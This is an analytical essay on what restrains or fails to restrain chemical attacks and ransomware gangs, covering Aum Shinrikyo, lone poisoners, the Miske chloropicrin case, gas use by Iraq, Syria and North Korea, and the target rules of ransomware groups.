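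### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On 27 June 1994 cult members released sarin near a dormitory in Matsumoto where three judges lived. The judges were due to rule on a fraud case that landowners had brought against the cult. All three fell ill, and more than a year later the court had still not ruled. The cult also treated the attack as a test. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reports that the attack poisoned about 600 residents and rescuers, of whom 58 were admitted to hospital and seven died. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* now gives eight deaths and 140 injuries. Its figures come from criminal trial records, which probably explains why the number of injured is much lower.

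Suspicion first fell on a local man who kept chemicals at home. On 9 July a strong smell spread around the cult's compound near Mount Fuji. Police came, but the cult refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter. According to the Senate investigators, the visit apparently frightened the cult into destroying the equipment it had used in Matsumoto. It therefore had no tested way of spreading sarin the following March. If the investigators are right, the visit may have saved many lives in Tokyo.

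From January 1995, Japanese newspapers and broadcasters reported that the police were investigating the cult. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* explains that Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid. On 20 March, five senior members released sarin on five trains during the morning rush hour. The government counts 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injured, and the injury figure is the number of people who received victims' benefits. Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan* gives the later figure of 14 deaths.

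Chemical weapons experts told the Senate investigators that tens of thousands could have died if the cult had made better sarin and spread it more effectively. That is a worst case, since it assumes that a group with a long history of bungling would have got everything right in a hurry. But incompetence, not reluctance to kill, kept the number of deaths down.

Expecting a police raid led the cult to hide its weapons in 1990 but to use them in 1995. Lessing's theory of conditional enforcement helps explain the change. In 1990 the cult could hope that the police would find nothing, so it was worth giving up the weapons for a time. By 1995 it expected a raid whatever it did, so it had nothing to gain by holding back. Escobar also resumed his bombings once he was on the run.

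In May and July 1995, some followers who were still free tried to release cyanide gas in Tokyo stations, but killed nobody. By early September the police had arrested 398 followers. Like the Islamic State, Aum stopped because it had lost its laboratories and its leaders.

At least one member did hold back. Shortly before the sarin attack, the cult left luggage fitted with sprayers at Kasumigaseki, a station in the centre of Tokyo's government district. The member assigned to fill the sprayers with botulinum toxin reportedly chose not to, perhaps out of conscience or fear of what would follow. This probably saved nobody, because the cult's toxin had never worked, but it shows that one reluctant member can spoil a plan that needs several people.

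### What Japan's crime syndicates did

Japan also had the yakuza, one of the old mafias that Reuter and Paoli consider disciplined enough to give orders and punish disobedience. If organised criminals police dangerous newcomers, the yakuza were unusually well placed to police Aum, since some of them were doing business with the cult.

Aum made amphetamines, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) relayed a newspaper report that two gangs had refused to buy them because they disliked the quality and were wary of getting involved with such a controversial sect. The refusals reportedly did not keep Aum from finding a buyer, as it improved the drug and struck a deal with the Yamaguchi-gumi, Japan's largest crime syndicate.

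In April 1995 an attacker stabbed Hideo Murai, the cult's head of science, to death in front of police officers and television crews. The police later arrested a member of a crime syndicate over the murder. They suspected that either organised crime or Asahara himself had ordered it to stop Murai from revealing the relationship between the two. On either theory, the motive was to keep a secret rather than to punish the use of sarin, and the murder came a month too late to prevent the subway attack.

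### People who act alone

Aum's inner circle was small, but many people who use or try to use CBRN weapons have no group at all. START keeps a database of individuals who have done either, separate from its database of events. Binder reports that it covers 541 identified people from 1932 to 2024, with ideological or criminal motives. Of these, 184 (34%) acted alone.

Of the 184 lone actors, 136 had criminal motives, 12 were right-wing extremists and 11 were Islamists. Islamists nearly always worked with others, in small cells or larger organisations. So the theories about supporters, allies and leaders apply to most of the terrorists in the database but to few of the criminals. Twelve individuals, all with criminal motives, carried out plots that each killed at least five people, and together they killed 203.

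That is almost ten times as many deaths as in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined, although the database spans nine decades. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. START's researchers judged from public reports that the others probably did not. This judgement is fairly weak, because the database has no information on education for 393 of the 541 people, and newspapers may not mention a killer's schooling. Still, it suggests that killing several people does not require the specialist skill Aum's biologists lacked.

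START's separate prototype database of purely criminal cases contains 71 events, mainly from 2014 to 2023, of which 48 were attacks or attempts. They caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Individuals were responsible for 87% of the events. Nine of the attacks involved biological agents, all of them toxins rather than germs.

Many of these people attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. Binder notes that some of the largest casualty counts were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference about what the poison would do. Much of the case for self-restraint assumes that people foresee and fear the consequences, which doesn't describe someone who has no idea how many people a chemical will injure.

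The figures have serious gaps:

- The United States accounts for 44 of the 71 criminal events and 187 of the 541 individuals. Binder thinks the openness of American courts is the main reason.
- The database of individuals leaves out anyone the researchers could not identify, so a careful poisoner whom nobody ever caught is missing.
- The criminal database includes several older cases because they were noteworthy, which probably raises the average number of casualties. On the other hand, some injuries went uncounted.
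- The two databases may include some of the same killings, so nobody should add their deaths together.

Neither database can show what share of people restrain themselves. Almost everyone has access to something poisonous and very few use it on anyone, so self-restraint among individuals must be extremely common. But it gives little protection against the few who do attack. A wary member of a group can warn the others or refuse to help, but a lone attacker has no accomplices who might do so.

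### Tear gas in Honolulu's nightclubs

One criminal organisation was responsible for five of the 71 events. Its leader, Michael Miske, owned a termite-control company in Honolulu and a nightclub. According to *Testimony*, a report from Miske's trial (Lind 2024), his associates released chloropicrin, a fumigation chemical, in five competing clubs between 2015 and 2017. Chloropicrin has effects similar to tear gas, and an FBI toxicologist testified that it can kill in extreme circumstances.

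The motive was commercial. According to Civil Beat's *Plea Agreement Details How Miske Allegedly Ordered A Chemical Attack* (2021), Ashlin Akau admitted to releasing the chemical in a club called Ginza in March 2017. Another associate, Jacob Smith, told her that Miske wanted Ginza's customers to go to his own club and was paying $3,000 for the job. Lind (2024), in *Chemical attacks described by witnesses in Miske trial*, also reports an earlier quarrel, in which Smith beat up an officer of the company that owned Ginza after Miske took offence at a social media post.

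The group probably chose chloropicrin because it was convenient. Miske's company used the chemical to warn people away from buildings under fumigation, so his associates could take it from work. It could also empty a club while drawing far fewer police than a shooting would have.

Binder points out that the company also had a much more dangerous fumigant, which the group did not use in the clubs. That could have been restraint, but the milder chemical was enough to drive customers out, and deaths would have brought a murder investigation. None of the testimony and guilty pleas that Lind and Civil Beat describe includes a discussion of which chemical to use.

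They also don't mention any criminal, inside the group or outside it, who objected to the gas. An associate named Lindsey Kinney said he was attacked for refusing to carry out a killing for Miske, but the judge dismissed the charges over that incident, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024). If Kinney was telling the truth, people in Miske's circle could refuse an order, though at some risk. No similar account has emerged of anyone refusing to take part in the chemical attacks, for which several people volunteered or took money.

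The attackers may not have thought they were doing anything exceptional, and a taboo on chemical weapons cannot restrain people who do not realise they are using one. Akau's lawyer said she believed the chemical was pepper spray. Miske's lawyers compared the attacks to "pranks" and asked witnesses whether anyone exposed in the clubs had needed hospital treatment. All the witnesses who had answered by late March 2024 said no.

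American law defines chemical weapons more broadly, counting any toxic chemical that someone uses for a forbidden purpose, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. In July 2024 a jury convicted Miske of 13 crimes, including murder, conspiracy to use a chemical weapon and two counts of using one, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Kailua Man Found Guilty of Racketeering Conspiracy, Murder, and 11 Related Charges* (2024). He died in custody that December. His half-brother, John Stancil, who had supplied the chemical, received the maximum of 20 years for racketeering conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miske Enterprise Member Sentenced to 20 Years in Federal Prison*. Such penalties might deter a future gang that hears about them, but there is no sign that any of Miske's associates knew about them in advance.

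### Members and strangers

Miske and the leader of Aum both had strong control over their followers and used it to order attacks. According to *The Miske Trial* (Lind, 2024), Smith testified that he carried out assaults because he needed money for his family, wanted status in Miske's eyes and felt protected from retaliation. Miske could have forbidden the chemical attacks by threatening to withdraw pay, status and protection from anyone who disobeyed. Aum had an even stronger hold over its inner circle, since a member who left would have faced prison or murder.

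These methods don't work on a stranger. A poisoner with a grudge against his employer earns nothing from a gang, seeks no status in it and does not rely on it for protection. The gang could still use violence against him, but it would first have to learn of his plan. The Chapitos could threaten fentanyl cooks because the cooks bought chemicals and sold to traffickers, so other criminals knew who they were.

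A gang also has little reason to try to stop a lone attacker. The Chapitos were being blamed for other people's fentanyl. But when a lone attacker poisons people, the police look for that person, not the local gang, so the gang suffers almost no consequences. It might intervene if a poisoning on its streets brought in hundreds of officers, but usually only after the first attack.

The people best placed to stop a lone attacker are therefore relatives, colleagues, employers and the police. Insiders were involved in a relatively large share of the criminal cases, and employers can help prevent such cases by controlling who has access to dangerous materials. They would have no such control over someone working at home with ordinary supplies and advice from an AI model.

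Groups are also easier to detect than lone attackers, because their members talk. Ten people charged with Miske pleaded guilty, and several associates testified against him.

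## Iraq, Syria and North Korea

Fear of retaliation does little to deter a lone poisoner whom nobody can identify, but it should deter governments, even the hostile ones that American officials have called "rogue states".

The term "rogue state" has no agreed definition. American officials used it widely in the 1990s for governments they accused of sponsoring terrorism and seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, put Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea in this group. The political scientist Robert Litwak argued in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000) that politics decided which countries were included. Cuba was included largely because of American domestic politics, while Syria, which had chemical weapons and supported armed groups, was usually left out because Washington wanted its help in Middle East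 peace talks. The State Department dropped the term in 2000, and President George W. Bush's administration revived it. Critics such as Noam Chomsky have applied it to the United States.

People who call a government a "rogue state" often mean that it ignores threats that would deter others. The record of chemical weapons in Iraq, Syria and North Korea can help check that.

### Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s

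Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, invaded Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons on a scale not seen since the First World War, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* (Zanders, 2019). The war was also the first in which an army used nerve agents on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical weapons, but it gave other governments no way to investigate or respond to a breach. Iran could not retaliate on anything like the same scale. The United States, which wanted to prevent an Iranian victory, took Iraq off its list of terrorism sponsors in 1982 and supported it during the war.

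Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish citizens. The worst attack, on the town of Halabja on 16 March 1988, killed thousands. Lawfare quotes Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin and the official in charge of the campaign, promising party leaders that he would kill the Kurds with chemical weapons and asking, "Who is going to say anything?" Historians still disagree about whether Saddam himself ordered the attack, a question that *Saddam Hussein's role in the gassing of Halabja* (2021) examines.

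Saddam believed that gas had stopped Iran's ground offensives, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. When Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990 and a US-led coalition prepared to drive it out, Iraq had chemical weapons, recent experience of using them and a leader who thought they had saved his country.

### Three explanations for 1991

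Iraq used no chemical weapons against the coalition. The best-known explanation is the threat of retaliation. In Geneva on 9 January 1991, the American secretary of state, James Baker, hinted to the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that a chemical attack might bring a nuclear response.

American intelligence officers put more weight on military obstacles. In a note of 12 March 1991, reproduced in the US Department of Defense's *Factors Deterring Iraqi Use of Chemical Weapons* (1995), they listed Iraqi miscalculation and the speed of the coalition's advance as major factors, but warned that intelligence on the subject was limited. Another assessment, released by the US Department of Defense (1995), added that bombing had destroyed Iraq's chemical weapons factories. Iraq had made its agents as needed during the war with Iran, and older stocks may have deteriorated.

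The third explanation is that Saddam lost control of his units. The same assessment suggested that he probably kept personal authority over chemical weapons, so a fast attack and broken communications would have left no time for an order to arrive. But broken communications matter less if the troops had no chemical munitions to fire. Iraqi officers whom the Americans interrogated agreed that nobody had issued any to their divisions, according to FAS's *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons*, and coalition troops found none in the stocks they captured in and around Kuwait.

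None of these military problems explains why Iraq put only conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraq had chemical warheads for those missiles, and they landed far from Iraqi troops. FAS, in its account of the wartime threats, therefore attributes the missile decision to fear of retaliation and treats the battlefield as a separate question.

### What the captured records support

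American forces captured a large archive of Iraqi documents and recordings in 2003. It is better evidence of whether anyone decided against a weapon than exists for almost any armed group.

At a meeting in November 1990, Aziz warned that using chemical weapons "would give them an excuse for a nuclear attack". *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate* (2019), notes that this was about two months before Baker's hint. Iraqi leaders had reached the conclusion themselves and acted on it. In October a committee studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad, and in December the authorities practised evacuating a large suburb. Al-Majid, who had been confident that nobody would object to gassing Kurds, complained that month that the civil defence campaign was frightening people.

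The Americans had little intention of carrying out the threat, but the Iraqis believed the danger was real. President George H. W. Bush had rejected nuclear retaliation even for a chemical attack, according to his national security adviser, and the *Los Angeles Times* had reported in October 1990 that the military had no such plans.

David Palkki, who helped to run the archive, thinks this explanation is incomplete. According to the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents What We Now Know about Saddam's Iraq* (2010), he told a seminar that Saddam thought a nuclear strike was possible whether or not Iraq used gas, and believed Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. A threat deters less if its target expects the punishment anyway. Palkki also found the technical explanation weak, because the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam in January 1991 that all chemical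 and biological weapons were ready.

Aziz's remark suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Saddam may have thought a nuclear attack was possible whether or not he used gas, but more likely if he did. In Lessing's terms, using gas would then still have carried an extra punishment.

Bush's letter to Saddam, as quoted in The Peninsula, warned that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks "or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields". Iraq set fire to the oil fields but did not use its chemical weapons, so the warning alone can't explain what it did. Avey argues that Saddam thought the smoke would help against coalition aircraft and let commanders in the field decide when to light the fires, but wanted chemical weapons as a deterrent and so kept them under his own control. A trusted bodyguard ran a separate radio and telephone network to carry Saddam's orders to the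 missile commander, who had instructions to fire the chemical weapons on a specific order or after a massive strike on Iraq.

Benjamin Buch and Scott Sagan, in an article that MTV Lebanon (2013) republished, call the weapons Saddam's "final trump card". He held them back to deter a nuclear attack and a march on Baghdad. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and he later believed his weapons were part of the reason. Someone whose weapons deter attack has a strong reason to keep them in reserve, but most criminals and small armed groups have no use for such a deterrent.

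Researchers still disagree about the missiles. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, used the same kind of captured records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in sparing Israeli targets from weapons of mass destruction. Golov tested the effect of American and Israeli signals, so Saddam may still have decided on his own to keep the weapons in reserve. Judging by the recordings, he expected to use chemical warheads only if the other side used unconventional warheads first.

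The evidence rules out a moral objection as the reason Saddam held back during the war. Within weeks of the ceasefire, Iraqi helicopters dropped chemical bombs on Shia rebels in the south, and Saddam credited his weapons with helping to crush the revolt, according to the Iraq Survey Group. The rebels could not retaliate, and no foreign power had promised to retaliate for them.

### Syria after Ghouta

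Syria's government, under Bashar al-Assad, used gas against people who could not respond in kind, but in this case outsiders did make threats. In August 2012 President Obama called chemical weapons a red line. A year later government forces fired sarin rockets into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States prepared to bomb Syria. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons, to avoid the strikes and under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

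Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients rather than finished agents, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced in August 2014 that the most dangerous category had been destroyed. But government helicopters were already dropping chlorine, which no country can give up altogether. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon, yet nobody bombed Syria for doing so until 2018, four years after these attacks began. The 2013 threat affected the government's choice of chemicals more than its willingness to use them.

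Assad had not given up sarin either. In March 2017 his aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah, and in April they dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at the airbase involved. A year later, the government killed dozens of people with chlorine in Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

After Douma, the United States accused the government of one more chlorine attack, in May 2019, but no mass killing with gas followed in the five years that Assad remained in power. The second round of strikes may have deterred him. However, the government also had much less need of gas, because the rebels in Douma surrendered almost immediately after the attack and, with Russian help, it had recovered most of the country's big cities. Captured records have partly settled the matter for Iraq, but none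 has yet done so for Syria.

Diplomatic penalties seem to have achieved little. The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve 19 open questions about its first declaration. When Syria did not, the other members suspended its voting rights. The dispute still stayed much the same until Assad fell, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025).

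### What inspectors found

Assad's government promised in 2013 to give up all its chemical weapons, but since his fall in December 2024 inspectors have learned how incomplete its declaration was. It had declared 26 sites. More than 100 others may have been part of the programme, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*. In May 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026), some were of the same type as the bombs used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and others matched the rockets fired at Ghouta, the attack that caused the 2013 crisis.

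Syria's new authorities have been much more cooperative. They say they have arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November Syria destroyed its first chemical missile from the old stockpile, according to a state news agency report described in Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

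Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, formerly led al-Nusra. He has good reasons to cooperate in destroying the country's chemical weapons, since he wants foreign governments to accept him and his enemy used the weapons on al-Sharaa's supporters. Destroying them is a real commitment, but he has not yet had to keep it while losing a war.

### A murder with VX

North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a large chemical arsenal, which South Korea's defence ministry has estimated at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, at Kuala Lumpur airport in Malaysia. He died soon afterwards. The women said that men had recruited them for what they thought was a television prank. Several North Korean suspects left the country the same day. North Korea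 denied responsibility, but Zanders notes that most people presume it was behind the murder.

North Korea's poisoning of one man in an airport shows that horror of chemical weapons does not hold its government back, but it does not show that the government would use them in a war. A battlefield attack would require tonnes of agent, leave no doubt about who was responsible and invite an attack on the regime by the United States and South Korea. The murder required a few grams and led to sanctions, expulsions and an American decision to put North Korea back on the list of terrorism sponsors, all of which its leaders could reasonably expect to survive.

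VX was an odd choice if the planners wanted to hide their responsibility, though, because few organisations could obtain it, while almost anyone could have carried out a shooting. Aum Shinrikyo, which used VX on critics in the 1990s, was one of those few. The planners may have expected doctors to mistake the death for a heart attack, or may have wanted other exiles to know who had done it. Nobody outside the regime has established which.

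In March 2018 somebody carried out a similar attack, using a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a British woman later died after coming into contact with the container. Zanders writes that all the evidence points to Russia, which had announced the destruction of its declared chemical weapons six months before the attack. Unlike North Korea, Russia belongs to the treaty, but membership didn't prevent an attack that was small enough to deny.

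North Korea's non-use of chemical weapons in war is weak evidence of restraint. It has not fought a major war of its own since 1953, and it has faced no emergency that might have pushed it to use them.

### Would a state arm terrorists?

A government might attack an enemy through somebody else to escape retaliation. President George W. Bush gave this as a reason for invading Iraq, saying in 2004 that there had been a real risk of Saddam passing weapons to terrorist networks (PBS, 2004). By then the Iraq Survey Group had judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, so it had no chemical arsenal to pass on.

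*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that a government would hand over a nuclear weapon only if it expected to avoid the blame. In the decade of terrorist attacks they studied, investigators identified the group responsible for 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country. Identifying the group's sponsor would also be easy, because few states sponsor terrorism, most sponsored groups have only one sponsor, and among those sponsors only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would therefore probably face the same retaliation as if it had used the bomb itself.

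The argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, with two reservations. The attacks in the data were conventional, and groups that often claim such attacks might not claim a nuclear one. Also, a government might help a group if it believed, even wrongly, that it could hide its role. But a leader who valued his own survival would be taking an enormous risk by handing over a weapon he could no longer control. States have been more willing to help other states. North Korea helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

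The case is weaker for chemical weapons. A small attack with chlorine, which is sold worldwide, would give investigators fewer clues and would not bring nuclear retaliation. Lieber and Press's argument also covers only deliberate gifts. Fear of retaliation can stop a government from giving its weapons away, but it does not protect them from theft after the government collapses. When inspectors first returned to Syria in March 2025, they visited five sites and found that some had been looted or bombed, according to The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports warnings that remaining stocks may be vulnerable to theft.

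### Norms, military culture and fear

The Second World War is a broader test, because both sides could retaliate and had agreed, to varying degrees, to limit the same kinds of attack. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared how three limits held up between Britain and Germany: those on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on gas. The first two collapsed early in the war, but the ban on gas lasted to the end.

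Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about how it ought to fight. The German navy thought of submarines as a way to sink trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing the enemy's homeland. Each went beyond the limits on its preferred method. Neither country's armed forces were keen on gas, so few officers had prepared for it or pressed to use it. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the difference, since each side could hit back in all three cases. International rules can't either, because the rules on submarines were at least as clear as those on gas.

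Legro's theory explains well why the British and German armies, which could have used gas, did not. It explains Iraq in 1991 less well. Iraqi commanders had years of practice with gas and a leader who admired it, so their military culture should have favoured using it again. They did not use it, which suggests that fear of a much stronger enemy can override military culture. Britain and Germany were more evenly matched, which left more room for culture to matter.

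Norms probably still matter by keeping gas out of officers' plans and giving outsiders a reason to punish its use. The ban on chemical weapons gave Obama a basis for his red line in Syria, and the threats that followed led to the removal of most of the declared stockpile. But the norm did little to restrain the rulers of Iraq and Syria themselves. Both governments gassed people who couldn't retaliate, and stopped or changed their methods mainly when someone powerful might retaliate.

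Even leaders who take a taboo seriously can abandon it. Thomas Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) draws on psychological research into sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary gains. A leader who would be disgusted by the idea of using a forbidden weapon to save money or shorten a campaign may see its use as tragic instead of unthinkable when something equally sacred, such as the nation's survival, is at stake. Britain had promised not to use gas first, but in 1940 it prepared to use it against German troops if they landed on its beaches.

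Threats of retaliation are also weakest at that point, because a government that expects to be destroyed has little left to lose. Saddam kept his chemical weapons for such an emergency, as Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers reportedly intended to do. When American troops did march on Baghdad in 2003, Saddam no longer had any.

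## Ransomware gangs: rules on targets, and the take-up of AI

Saddam Hussein used poison gas on people nobody would avenge, but not when a stronger power might retaliate. Ransomware gangs choose their victims in a similar way, and many put their rules in writing, so outsiders can compare the rules with what the gangs do.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that it can't use them. The attackers demand money for the key, and usually also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. The people who write the software rarely carry out the attacks. According to Krebs on Security (2023), developers maintain the code and servers, while partners called affiliates attack the victims and generally keep 60% to 80% of any ransom. Dark Reading's *Holiday Spirit?* reports that LockBit, for years one of the biggest gangs, took a 20% cut.

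This arrangement makes rules hard to enforce. The gang's name is on the ransom note, so its leaders attract most of the police attention after an outrageous attack. The affiliate collects most of the money, works under a nickname and can rent from another gang if this one expels him. Unlike the bosses of Schelling's single hijacking organisation, ransomware leaders depend on people who suffer little when an attack causes outrage.

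### The ban on Russian targets

Many gangs forbid attacks on Russia and the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. The best evidence of how seriously criminals take this rule comes from BlackCat, a Russia-based gang also known as ALPHV. In December 2023, after a police operation against it, the gang announced that it was dropping all its other rules.

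The likely reason is that the Russian state can reach these people and Western police usually can't. Russia has arrested ransomware criminals when it chose to. In January 2022 its security service detained members of the gang REvil, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. A gang that attacked Russian hospitals or banks would give the authorities a much stronger reason to act, so the arrangement is close to one in which the state leaves gangs alone as long as they spare Russian targets.

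The gangs lose little money by following the rule, because they can still attack the rich companies of North America and Western Europe. The rule is also easier to enforce than others, because developers have often written it into the software. The software checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian or a neighbouring country's language. Affiliates can't easily get around this check, although anyone who obtains the source code can delete it.

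It is uncertain how often affiliates have broken the rule, since Western researchers hear less about Russian victims than about Western ones. But BlackCat kept the rule when it was angry, short of affiliates and offering them almost anything else. Few of the rules that armed groups and criminals have announced have held under similar pressure.

### The forum bans of 2021

In May 2021 an attack by the gang DarkSide led to a six-day shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Drivers faced shortages, and President Biden hinted at action against the gangs.

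Administrators of criminal forums, the websites where gangs advertised and looked for affiliates, were the first to react with a ban, rather than gang leaders. On 13 May the Russian-language forum XSS said it would forbid ransomware sales, rentals and affiliate programmes, according to CyberScoop's *Russian cybercrime forum XSS claims to ban ransomware following Colonial Pipeline hack*. Exploit followed a day later, and RaidForums a few hours after that. The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* called the three forums the top destinations for most cybercrime groups.

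The XSS administrator explained the decision in terms of risk. In a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2021), he wrote that there was "too much publicity" and that the word "ransomware" had become "dangerous and toxic". He also complained that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had been forced "to make excuses" to foreigners over the pipeline, according to a translation in The Cyber Post. These remarks don't mention the people who had run out of petrol. The administrator feared trouble with the authorities, apparently in Moscow as well as Washington.

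DarkSide closed within days, saying that somebody had seized its servers and emptied the account it used to pay affiliates. That may have been true, or DarkSide may have stolen its affiliates' money and blamed the police. REvil announced that affiliates could no longer attack health care, education or the government of any country, and would need approval before infecting a victim. Another gang, Avaddon, made a similar promise. Krebs on Security reported that the security company Intel 471 thought the operators were probably retreating from the spotlight more than "suddenly discovering the error of their ways".

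REvil's promise held for less than two months. In early July an attack through the software company Kaseya spread REvil's ransomware to hundreds of businesses and to schools in New Zealand. The attackers may not have chosen the schools, but anyone who spreads ransomware through a supplier gives up most control over who gets it.

The forum bans hurt some criminals much more than others. The forums lost one kind of advertising but kept the rest of their business, including advertisements from people selling access to hacked networks. Large gangs such as REvil and Avaddon already had enough affiliates, so they stopped advertising and relied on recommendations. Small gangs had no such network of affiliates, and two of them, Ako and Everest, appeared to shut down that weekend.

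Ransomware gangs soon advertised elsewhere. On 22 July the security company Flashpoint noticed an advertisement on the messaging service Jabber from a fairly new gang, AvosLocker, which had hired a company that sends spam to lists of criminals. Flashpoint's *After Ransomware Ads Are Banned On Cybercrime Forums, Alternative Platforms Being Used* adds that LockBit was recruiting on its own site, and that a new forum called RAMP had attracted 350 users in just over a week. As with the Sinaloa fentanyl ban, much of the forbidden trade moved beyond the reach of those who had forbidden it. The forum administrators could delete posts and close accounts, but they had no gunmen to enforce the ban.

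DarkSide's people also reappeared, as a gang called BlackMatter. It lasted about four months and then became BlackCat in February 2022, according to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy.

### LockBit's apology

On 18 December 2022 a LockBit affiliate attacked the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, known as SickKids. The hospital warned families to expect delays in diagnosis and treatment. Thirteen days after the attack, LockBit apologised, offered a free decryption tool and said it had blocked the affiliate who had "violated our rules".

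Those rules were much looser than the apology implied. Affiliates were to attack medical institutions "very carefully and selectively", as quoted by teiss, a cybersecurity news site. The rules forbade encrypting files where the damage could cause deaths, as in a heart or maternity hospital, but allowed affiliates to steal data from any medical institution. Affiliates therefore had to judge for themselves which hospitals were off limits, and they kept most of any ransom paid by those they attacked.

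The apology cost LockBit little, at most its 20% share of a ransom that SickKids, a children's hospital, might never have paid. The hospital had already restored about half its priority systems without help, and the decryption tool apparently worked only on some of the affected machines. HotHardware's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Issues Rare Apology For Attacking SickKids Hospital* notes that the gang's affiliates had attacked other hospitals around the world and still demanded payment.

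If LockBit's statement was true, it did punish somebody, and that counts as policing. But it acted after nearly two weeks of bad publicity, in a case involving sick children at Christmas. Hospitals that drew less attention got no apology. That suggests the leaders were responding more to the press coverage than to the breach of the rule.

### BlackCat and Change Healthcare

BlackCat had also promised to leave hospitals alone, according to SecurityWeek, but its affiliates attacked health care while the promise still stood. In December 2023 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) announced that it had infiltrated the gang and was offering a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. A senior Justice Department official said the tool had allowed health care and emergency services to come back online.

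The gang briefly regained control of its website and, in retaliation, told affiliates, "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere," as long as they stayed out of the CIS. It also raised their share of each ransom to 90% and promised to isolate their accounts from one another. These offers suggest that the gang feared losing its affiliates. It lifted the limits on hospitals partly to threaten the American authorities and partly to recruit.

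Health care then became the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data BlackCat leaked between mid-December and late February. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the health department, updated in February 2024, called this "likely" a response to the gang's announcement. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because the advisory gives no share for health care before the announcement, and gangs usually leak the data of victims who refuse to pay, so the list omits most victims who paid.

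In the third week of February 2024 a BlackCat affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments and prescriptions for much of the American health system. The attack disrupted prescription services for weeks. The company apparently paid a $22 million ransom, according to Krebs on Security (2024). On 3 March somebody calling himself Notchy wrote on RAMP, the forum that had grown after the bans of 2021, that he had carried out the attack and BlackCat had cheated him of his share. At the promised rate he was owed $19.8 million. He said he still had the stolen data, which the company had reportedly paid the gang to destroy. BlackCat then shut down.

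Lessing's theory fits BlackCat's behaviour fairly well. The rule against attacking hospitals had some value to the gang while it hoped that sparing them would keep the Americans from making it a priority. Once the FBI had seized its site, the gang expected to be hunted anyway and saw little reason to hold back. Escobar resumed his bombings in a similar position. But the theory does not show that the police should have left BlackCat alone. The gang had attacked more than 1,000 organisations, and its rule had not protected the hospitals that its affiliates had already hit. The attack on Change Healthcare might also have happened under the old rules, because the company is not a hospital and an affiliate who wanted $22 million could have argued that the rules did not cover it.

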